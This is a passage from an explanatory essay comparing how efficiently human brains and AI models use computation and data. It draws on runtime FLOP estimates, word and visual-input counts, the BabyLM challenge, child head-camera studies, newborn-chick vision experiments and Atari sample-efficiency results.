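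Mistral doesn't state the model's speed in tokens per second. For its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 69 to 138 tokens per second, depending on the provider. At 100 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 would need:

52 billion parameters × 2 FLOP × 100 tokens per second ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s

That is a hundredth of the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and about equal to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The result is similar for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with a stated speed. It has 49 billion active parameters and writes 78.1 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, and these figures work out to 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

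The model also produces words faster. Olin-Ammentorp puts human conversation at about 200 words a minute, while 100 tokens per second is about 4,500.

| | Rate | Words per minute | FLOP per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain, central estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 200 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens per second | 10^13 FLOP/s | 4,500 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Model with 5 trillion active parameters, same speed | 10^15 FLOP/s | 4,500 | 1.3 × 10^13 |

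Per word, Mistral Large 4 uses about 2,000 times less computation than a person talking. The last row is there because the leading closed models may be much bigger. Patel guesses they have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Even if such a model used all of them for every token, it would only match the brain's rate of computation, and would still use about 20 times less computation per word than a person talking.

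Energy measurements support this without relying on any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. At 20 watts, a person's brain uses about 6 joules per word while talking. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements for 12 language models on Nvidia chips and found that the models used clearly less. He counts all of the brain's power as used for speech, including the power used for seeing and keeping the body alive, because a person can't switch those off.

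Both results depend on serving many users at once. To write each token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, so operators process many users' requests together, which is called batching, to make each fetch serve many users. The brain doesn't need batching. A copy of Mistral Large 4 serving one user, with each parameter stored in one byte, would have to fetch about 5 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's H100 can fetch at most 3.3. A FLOP count therefore understates the hardware needed to run one copy alone, though not to run thousands.

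### Long reasoning and the quality of the work

Comparing computation per word makes a model look too efficient if it writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. People also think before they write, so it is better to compare whole tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a comparison of the company's models, reports that Mistral Large 4 takes 14.8 minutes per benchmark task at its medium reasoning setting, while the much smaller Mistral Small 4 takes 1.7 minutes. If Mistral Large 4 spent all of that time writing at 100 tokens per second, it would use about 9 × 10^15 FLOP, as much as a brain uses in 9 seconds.

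In an eight-hour working day, a brain running at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, enough for Mistral Large 4 to process about 280 million tokens. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the same day's compute would be enough for only 2.8 million tokens. An AI agent could plausibly use that many if it spent hours on a programming project, repeatedly rereading files and running tests. Very long inputs also take more than 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones. On long projects, the model therefore uses much less compute than the brain if the central estimate is right, but that advantage could disappear if the low estimate is right.

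This arithmetic doesn't account for quality. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100 and a cheap test can identify the right answer, its cost per solution is about 100 times its cost per attempt, which may still be less than a person's. If it never solves the problem, there is no cost per solution to compare. More active parameters don't guarantee better work. In a table in the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46 on a general index with 42 billion active parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 44 with 104 billion.

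The brain is therefore much less useful as evidence of room for improvement at runtime than in training. Models already run far below the brain's rate on tasks they do well, so the comparison shows no room for improvement there, although there may be plenty. For tasks that models can't yet do, the brain's rate still shows what is achievable.

### One training run, many copies

A developer can train one model and copy it, but each person has to learn separately. Raising a thousand accountants therefore takes about 10^27 FLOP of brain computation. Grok 4's training took as much computation as raising 500 people, so if copies of a model like it did the work of more than 500 people, training it would have taken less computation than raising them.

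The same reasoning applies to Patel's point about spreading training over billions of sessions. Spread over one billion sessions, Grok 4's training comes to 5 × 10^17 FLOP per session, or about 8 minutes of brain activity. By contrast, someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 35 years uses about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the job, a quarter of what their upbringing took.

Developers pay to train a model once but pay to run it for every token, so they have had more reason to reduce running costs. One way they do this is with mixtures of experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model uses only four of its 128 expert subnetworks at each step, plus one that is always active. Developers also train small networks for longer than they would if they were considering training costs alone, as in the bird-call example. Part of the extra training computation is therefore a deliberate way to reduce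 running costs, and counting it all as waste would overstate the inefficiency.

AI companies have reason to train efficiently, because a company with a limited number of chips can turn any saving into a better model. Transformer reports that the biggest companies have invested heavily in more efficient algorithms and run many experiments before committing to a large training run. So the fact that many users share the cost of training is only weak evidence that easy savings remain.

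The cost of training a model can't always be spread across many users. If only one firm needs a model to learn its filing system, that firm bears the whole expense, and inefficient learning costs as much as it would for a human employee. Very fast progress would create a similar problem, because each model would be in use for less time before a better one replaced it. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which the time available for training halves whenever software progress doubles in speed, and the results hardly changed.

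### Whether a FLOP of AI work equals a FLOP of brain work

To justify assuming that the two are equally useful, Forethought considers a company with 10^21 FLOP/s, enough to complete the 10^28 FLOP training run in about four months. If the company then runs the system on the same chips, and matching one expert takes 10^15 FLOP/s, it has the equivalent of a million experts. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that is about 30 copies of each, thinking 30 times as fast, which matches Forethought's definition of the system.

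The runtime figures above suggest that real systems may achieve more per FLOP than a brain does, at least on work that models already do well. Suppose the future system could do an expert's work with 10^13 FLOP/s. The same chips would then do the work of 100 million experts. Training would have produced much more than one person's skill, so comparing it with a single upbringing would exaggerate how inefficient it was.

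Forethought's figures allow a rough correction. Elsewhere in the paper, it estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about as much as two doublings of the number of copies a company can run. At that ratio, a 2-OOM advantage at runtime is worth 1 OOM of training efficiency, so the gap would fall from 4 OOMs to 3. The estimate of two doublings is speculative. It is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

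The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Forethought requires equal usefulness only on average, and the average depends mostly on whatever the AI does least efficiently. If half of a researcher's work took the AI a thousandth of the brain's computation, and the other half, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, took ten times the brain's, the whole job would take about five times the brain's computation. Reducing the computation for the first half even further would barely change that total. At the same exchange rate, the training gap would widen slightly, to about 4.3 OOMs.

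## How much data people and AI systems learn from

The 4-OOM gap is in computation. The gap in data depends on what one counts. A leading model trains on more than 100,000 times as much language as most people hear or read while growing up, but a child may take in more data than the model if everything that reaches the eyes counts.

### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper and lower limits on how much language people encounter. At the upper limit, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million by age 20. Children who grow up around little speech hear closer to 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20 if they don't read. These children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

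Frank compared these totals with GPT-3 and Chinchilla, two language models from 2020 and 2022. He found a gap of up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

Recordings of family life support his limits. Between 2006 and 2009, children from 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area wore a small recorder in a pocket, and software called LENA estimated how many words adults spoke clearly nearby. Across 3,213 recordings of 12 hours each, the average was about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million by age four. Families varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6,000 words a day at most ages. The software ignored television, overlapping speech and other children, so the true totals are somewhat higher, but probably still well below the 105 million words by age four in *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page that criticises AI hype. That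 figure, which the page itself calls "ludicrously high", assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. He rounds this to 200 million tokens, which makes little difference because the gap between people and AI systems is several orders of magnitude. The table uses his figure and Frank's, and counts a token as three quarters of a word.

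| Training text | Compared with a heavy reader aged 20 (4 × 10^8 words) | Compared with Patel's adult (2 × 10^8 tokens) | Compared with a 20-year-old who heard little speech (3 × 10^7 words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3: 5 × 10^11 tokens | 900 times | 2,500 times | 13,000 times |
| Chinchilla: 10^12 tokens | 1,900 times | 5,000 times | 25,000 times |
| Qwen 3, an open model from 2025: 3.6 × 10^13 tokens | 68,000 times | 180,000 times | 900,000 times |
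| A model trained on 10^14 tokens | 190,000 times | 500,000 times | 2.5 million times |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which is right for a model trained on 2 × 10^14 tokens. For a model trained on 10^13 tokens, the bottom of his range, the gap is 50,000-fold.

The gap has grown by nearly two orders of magnitude since GPT-3 because developers now use much more text. Text was cheap, and training on more of it produced better models, so the larger gap doesn't mean their algorithms have become worse at learning. The word ratio partly measures how much text developers chose to use, just as the compute ratio partly measures how much compute they chose to use.

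### Counting what the eyes send

A child doesn't learn only from words. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of today's neural networks, argues that a four-year-old has already received far more data than the biggest language models. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

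16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

A text collection of 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes per token, takes up 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child has therefore received 57 times as much data, which LeCun rounds to 50. He has since estimated all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. By that estimate, the child would have received about 12 times as much data.

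The LessWrong post on ways of learning from limited data corrects several of these assumptions. The most important correction is to the rate per fibre. In 2006, Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second in total, or 10 bits per second per fibre rather than the assumed 10 bytes (80 bits). The post also accounts for the overlap between what the two eyes see, and for the growth of training sets to about 4 × 10^13 tokens. The table applies the corrections one at a time to a 12-year-old who has been awake for 2 × 10^8 seconds.

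| Assumption changed | Visual data by age 12 | Text | Visual data as a multiple of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (LeCun's figures) | 3.2 × 10^16 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 200 |
| 10 bits per second per fibre | 4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 25 |
| Second eye adds only 20% | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 15 |
| 4 × 10^13 tokens of text | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 6.4 × 10^14 bits | 4 |
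| Text measured by its information content | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 15 |

The last correction raises the multiple again because stored text uses more bits than its information requires. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so a typical four-character token carries about 4 bits but takes 16 to store.

A 15-fold surplus is much smaller than a 200-fold one, but it still reverses the result of the word counts. The reversal is less secure than it looks, because the visual data gets no similar correction for repetition over time. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every morning receives millions of bits that add almost no new information. Le reports LeCun's reply that a system learning by prediction needs this kind of repetition. That reply has some merit, since a child who never saw the same thing twice could not learn what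 to expect.

But LeCun also gives a reason not to judge visual data by its volume. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss why systems that learn to predict text work much better than systems that learn to predict video. LeCun explains that most of the detail in a video is impossible to predict, so a good learner has to discard it and predict only a simplified version of the scene. For example, most of the bits in a video of a tree in the wind record where each leaf goes, while the useful lesson, that branches bend and trunks stay put, takes very few bits to record.

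Byrnes points out that the leading models are also trained on images and video, which a comparison with sighted people should include. Including them would reduce the child's lead by an unknown amount.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reach a very different estimate of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour, from typing to playing video games. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at 1 bit per character. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at 5 bits per second.

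*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the outcome, but pressing the same key harder does not count. The optic nerve figures instead measure the signals available to the brain, whether or not they affect what the person does.

The next table converts several published rates into totals by age 12 and compares them with the 1.6 × 10^14 bits in the text. The fourth row comes from *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a blog post that roughly estimates how much information the brain receives from the senses.

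| What the rate measures | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Multiple of the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour-sensing cells of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^17 bits | 2,000 |
| Optic nerve of one eye, at its maximum | 10^8 | 2 × 10^16 bits | 125 |
| Both optic nerves, corrected estimate | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 15 |
| Sensory input, rough estimate | 4.7 × 10^5 | 9.5 × 10^13 bits | 0.6 |
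| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^9 bits | 1/80,000 |

The bottom row gives almost the same gap as the word counts because, at about 5 bits per word, 2 × 10^9 bits is 400 million words, which is Frank's total for a heavy reader. Zheng and Meister's rate is roughly the rate of continuous speech, so applying it to every waking second is like assuming that a child listens to speech all day without a break.

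Zheng and Meister think this speed also roughly limits learning, though that is open to dispute. They calculate that someone who absorbed information at this speed day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. One objection is that the brain also learns from sights that people never consciously notice. They answer with experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself in response. The stripes limited the kittens to about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible line orientations, and describing that restriction takes only about 2 bits.

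The kittens had to look at stripes for a long time to learn those 2 bits, so they took in much more data than they kept. A model's training text is likewise much larger than the knowledge the model keeps. Comparing 10 bits per second with a model's training text therefore exaggerates the human advantage, because it compares what a person retains with what a model receives. The optic nerve figures understate the human advantage, because they include a great deal that no learner could use.

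Patel estimates that a person's total experience by adulthood, including sights and sounds, amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but he doesn't explain how he converts these into tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens has received 400 times as much data as the person. Measuring in bits from the optic nerve reverses the comparison, with the child receiving 15 times as much data as the model. Nobody has shown that either unit measures how useful the data is for learning.

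### People who are born blind or deafblind

Comparing blind and sighted people tests the importance of sensory data without choosing a unit. If abundant visual data explains why people need so few words, people who have never seen should need far more words or end up less capable. Patel argues that neither happens, and that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they may lack skills that depend on sight. Byrnes makes the same argument and extends it to deafblind people. He recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%.

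On those figures, a blind 12-year-old would have received at most about 2.4 × 10^13 bits, one seventh of the information in the text. A deafblind child would have received at most about 1.2 × 10^13 bits, or one thirteenth.

Sight is clearly not essential for general competence, but blind children still hear, touch and move, so it is harder to conclude that sensory data in general matters little. According to a guess in the LessWrong post, the other senses might double the visual total. If so, blindness removes only half of a child's data, and a blind child still receives about 15 times as much as the text contains. By Byrnes's percentages, blindness removes nearly all of it. The two estimates of how much data the other senses carry relative to vision differ by a factor of about 100, and neither rests on a careful measurement.

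Touch and movement may also matter in a way that bit counts don't measure, because they let children choose what to learn next. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that most six-month-olds have not worked out that unsupported objects fall, but ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, he says, babies in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch what happens. A blind child can also drop a toy and listen for it to land.

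Research on language development gives this idea some support. In the Denver study, the number of sounds children made and the number of turns they took in conversation predicted 7 to 16% of the variation in their language test scores. The effect is modest, and causation could run the other way, since children who are good at talking probably get more replies. The study is also about conversation rather than touch, so it is only indirect evidence about what blind or deafblind children gain from handling things.

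If blind children learn so well because they choose their own experiences, the original argument, that children have more data than models, becomes a claim about how children learn, namely that they get more out of each piece of data because they can act on the world.

Deafblindness should be a stronger test than blindness because it removes much more input, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Many deafblind people could see or hear when they were young, and an estimate of their input would have to include that early experience. Others learned language through intensive teaching by touch. Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites studies of how people deafblind from birth develop, so their claim about deafblindness is less secure than the one about blindness.

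Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and still develop full general intelligence. That may be true of some, but sign languages are complete languages, and a deaf child with signing parents could see about as much language as a hearing child hears. The lower half of Frank's range is better evidence because it comes from children who heard little language and still learned to reason about new tasks.

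### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according to Patel. Self-driving cars have had much more. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

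But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, how to judge distances and what pedestrians tend to do. The size of the gap depends on whether those years count as training.

| What counts as the teenager's training | Hours | Waymo's multiple | Tesla's multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving practice only | 20 | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Every waking hour up to age 16 | 93,000 | 70 | 3,600 |

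Counting the earlier years cuts both multiples by nearly 4 OOMs. Patel says a gap of 3 to 4 OOMs remains even then, which fits the Tesla figure but not the Waymo one. Both figures are rough, because the companies don't necessarily train on every mile and they also use large amounts of simulated driving. The software also has to fit on a computer in the car, so it may need extra data to make up for its small size.

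Counting every waking hour of a teenager's life biases the comparison in favor of the machines, because most of childhood has nothing to do with traffic. Counting only the driving lessons biases it even more in favor of the teenager. There is no neutral figure in between, because nobody knows which childhood experiences make someone a better driver.

Byrnes accepts that 20 or 30 hours of lessons is the wrong number to compare with Waymo's. But he argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive after 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he thinks, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The LessWrong post puts this ability closer, with a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to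 drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Nobody has tried either experiment, and mileage figures can't show what such a system would do.

Patel argues that early training can't account for the whole gap between people and language models, because models still need a lot of data to learn a new skill after being trained on most of the internet. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Developers also pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single professional skill. Yet the same models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its input without changing its parameters.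 A model can therefore look extremely slow if one counts the examples needed to change its parameters, or about as fast as a person if one counts the pages it needs to read before doing a task.

The same is true of a single person. Someone who needed 20 hours of lessons to learn to drive in Britain might need one hour to get used to driving in France. The first 20 hours taught them most of what they needed for the second task, so the difference doesn't mean their brain became 20 times better at learning. A ratio between two amounts of data always reflects this kind of head start, so a 100,000-fold gap in words doesn't mean that algorithms can improve by 5 OOMs. To find out how much of the gap comes from the algorithm, researchers have to give different learners the same data and a similar starting point.

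## Experiments that give people, animals and machines the same data or the same task

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. By Frank's upper estimate, a child hears 10 million words before turning one and 100 million by about age eight. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a track added for 2026 that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

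The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants can use other text within the word limit. In 2025, the 100-million-word version had 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest was adult conversation. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers began that year to limit training to the equivalent of ten passes over the text. They considered dozens or hundreds of repeated exposures implausible for a child, and they had noticed that extra passes favoured teams with more computers.

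### Grammar from a child's supply of words

The main test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the human score comes from twenty paid adults who each judged 335 pairs. Individually they chose the expected sentence about 90% of the time, and their combined judgements were right 96% of the time.

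GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, has the best BLiMP scores in Bazin and colleagues' review. It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. No entry seems to have beaten it under the newer limit on repetition. The organisers' findings for 2026 are not yet available, so the scores for that round come from the public leaderboard and researchers' own papers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English score in the 100-million-word track as of 6 May. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested their own model, RecursiveGPT, under the same limits in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*.

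| Model | Maximum passes | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | No limit | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-BERT, 2025 version that reads left to right | 10 | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Best scores reported from the 2026 leaderboard | 10 | 73.1% | 80.75% |
| RecursiveGPT, 2026 | 10 | 72.2% | 80.7% |

The lower scores since 2024 don't mean that the methods got worse. There is the limit on passes, and the 2025 version of GPT-BERT in the table also predicts each word using only the words before it. Bazin and colleagues found that models that can also use the words after it do better on BLiMP.

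A model trained on 100 million words can come within 4 percentage points of an individual adult on common grammar. How much more data it would need to close the gap depends on which human score it has to match. GPT-BERT's error rate fell from 19% to 14% when its training text grew tenfold. If every further tenfold increase cut errors by the same proportion, it would match one adult's 10% error rate at about 1.3 billion words, and the 4% rate of the combined judgements at more than a trillion. These estimates deserve little trust, because they extrapolate from only two points and because extra text evidently improves BLiMP scores little beyond some point. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and Llama models of that size train on trillions of tokens.

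The models do worse on rarer constructions. Linguists have long argued about how children learn some rules they seldom hear examples of, such as how to turn a complicated statement into a question. On PoSH-Bench, a test built around such rules, a standard model (GPT-2) trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues say that children process syntax much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. So children still learn these constructions better than models do from the same number of words.

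Models trained on so little text also know little about the world. On a 2026 test of everyday physical knowledge, the ten entries that Yang and colleagues list scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would get 37.5%. On another test, of tracking what a box contains after someone has moved things in and out of it, they scored between 17% and 29%, where guessing would get 20%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* reports that models also did worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on those tasks. But a model and a child who get the same number of words don't get the same data, because the child also learns what boxes contain by opening them.

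Adding pictures hasn't fixed this so far. The competition has a track for models that learn from text and images, but none of the 2024 entries beat the organisers' own models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the form in which they supplied the images may have held entrants back.

### What did not help, and what did

Many entrants have tried to imitate the order in which children meet language, starting with simple text and making it gradually harder. They have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. Bazin and colleagues report that none of these rankings brought consistent improvements, although ordering the text was again the most popular approach in 2025. Selecting text according to the model's progress during training worked better, for example by choosing passages on which its predictions were uncertain.

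The evidence is mixed on whether models learn better from the kind of language that children hear. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, but in another experiment child-oriented text gave better results than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models probably learn syntax in different ways. Wilcox (2025), who helped organise the challenge, similarly reports that models can learn robust rules from as much text as a person encounters, but not yet in ways that people plausibly could.

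Changes to the training task or the network have improved results more. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) let a GPT-2 model learn how to divide words into pieces instead of fixing the pieces in advance, and the model's BLiMP score rose from 74.7% to 78.2%. Still, progress since 2024 has been slow. In the 2025 track with 100 million words, the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 43.5 across all the tests, including tests of resemblance to human behaviour, while the best new model averaged 39.0. New entries did better in the track with 10 million words, where the best averaged 42.3 and the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 37.4.

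As of the September 2026 snapshot, the highest overall score in the 10-million-word track was 42.25. Yang and colleagues credit it to Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research on its own. The best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. (These averages come from a different set of tests than those for 2025, so the two years can't be compared.) Of the ten entries, the one with the highest average on language tasks scored below zero on resemblance to people, which covers reading times and the order in which children learn words, so an entry can do well on the tasks without learning as a child does.

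Some of the recent gains also rely indirectly on more data than the fixed amount allows. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. This and two other changes raised their score by 11 points and put them first in the multilingual track when they submitted. Their model was trained on few words, but the model that wrote the summaries and translations had learned from far more. A parent who simplifies a story does something similar, but didn't need trillions of words to learn how.

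### Seeing through a child's eyes

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) describes a neural network trained on a sample of what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, to train the network to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

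They then tested whether the model could pick the picture that matched a word from a set of four. With pictures from the child's own recordings, it was right 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test. A network that started with no knowledge of objects or words had learned to match many words to objects from a small part of one child's experience.

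The test covered only 22 words, and the pictures showed the same rooms and toys as the training video. Accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds. Most two-year-olds who know the word "ball" can recognise a ball they have never seen before. The model had the advantage of written transcripts, so unlike the child it did not have to pick words out of a stream of sound. But it had only 1% of the child's experience, and it couldn't reach for anything or follow anyone's gaze.

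More video has helped, but models trained on it still do worse than models trained on photographs chosen by people. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained models on about 200 hours of video from one child. The best of them performed about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. Long and colleagues then released BabyView, 493 hours of sharper video from several children. Models trained on BabyView improved with more video but still did worse than models trained on curated data, particularly in vision.

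The original model may have learned more than the word test detected. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke and colleagues (2025) found units inside it that responded to kinds of object whose names it had never learned. The network had learned to distinguish these objects without words for them, as infants also seem to do. It is still worse than a child at using what it has learned in new settings.

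### Newborn chicks in a world with one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University can control everything a chick sees, which researchers can't do with a child. The chicks hatch in darkness and then live in a chamber whose walls are display screens. For their first week, the only object they see is a virtual one that turns through a limited range of angles. The researchers then show it from new angles beside an unfamiliar object and measure which one the chick stays near. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so a chick that recognises its object spends more time near it.

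For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They used those pictures to train vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network. The training used no labels and only adjusted the networks to represent pictures taken moments apart as similar. The networks could then recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks could, and the paper concludes that the networks needed no more data than the chicks.

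An earlier study from the laboratory reached the same conclusion for convolutional networks, an older type. A 2024 follow-up, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, also compared which viewpoints were hard for the chicks and for the networks. Networks that learned from the order of events tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

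These experiments control data better than any of the studies with children, and the apparent gap in sample efficiency disappears. But recognising one object is a small part of what a brain does. The comparison also isn't quite equal. The researchers used labelled examples to train a simple classifier that turned each network's internal activity into an answer, whereas the chicks received no labels and had to decide for themselves what to approach. On the other hand, the chicks should have been harder to match because they hatched with visual systems that evolution had shaped, while the networks started with random connections.

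### Two hours of Atari

Researchers can give a person and a machine the same game and count how much each plays. Machines used to need far more play than people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after training on about 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

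AlphaStar's developers weren't trying to limit how much it played. Researchers who want agents to learn from less play often use Atari 100k, a test that allows an agent 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games. Each move lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this is about 1 hour 50 minutes of play per game. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict the effects of its moves and uses those predictions to plan. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, its average score across the games is 2.43 and its median is 1.29.

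EfficientZero V2 beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games but falls far short in some of the others. A few very high scores pull the mean up to nearly twice the median. The agent does worst in long games where it must explore a lot before it scores any points. A person who sees a key and a locked door will probably try taking the key to the door, but an agent that starts with no knowledge has to discover this by accident.

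Even so, 15 wins in 26 games is striking for an agent that had never seen a picture before. The result may partly reflect fast, precise reactions rather than fast learning, since many Atari games reward such reactions. The count of moves also leaves out the computation the agent uses to plan and rehearse between moves.

### Taking away what people already know

Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much people's earlier knowledge helps them play a new game. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, monsters, a key and a door, then made versions without familiar cues. In one, plain blocks replaced the objects. In others, background patterns hid which surfaces a player could stand on, objects that did the same thing looked different, or the game was turned on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

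Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves. The same changes mostly did not affect a learning agent playing a smaller version, because it had not started with such expectations, but it did slow down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

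In this game, knowing what things look like and what they are for makes a person at least 10 times faster. This is a lower limit on the value of prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version people still expected objects to go on existing and to move in regular ways, and they knew how to steer a figure around a screen. Neither this experiment nor any other on adults could show that people with no prior knowledge would learn at the same speed as machines.

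*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing program that was given some of the knowledge people have. Its built-in assumptions are that a game consists of objects, some of which act on their own, and that collisions between objects have consequences. EMPA tries out possible rules, keeps those that fit what happens in the game, and plans by simulating it. Across 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as efficiently as people did, within minutes of play.

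One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so its results aren't evidence about the efficiency of deep learning. Another replies that EMPA shows how much of people's speed comes from prior knowledge, because an ordinary inference method learns about as quickly as they do once it has similar knowledge. The reply is persuasive for these games. However, EMPA received each game as a list of objects and positions, so it never had to learn to identify objects in images. The games also suited its assumptions, which the researchers had written in by hand. To learn quickly in many fields, an AI system would need a way to acquire such knowledge without a programmer supplying it.

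### Learning new rules in one session

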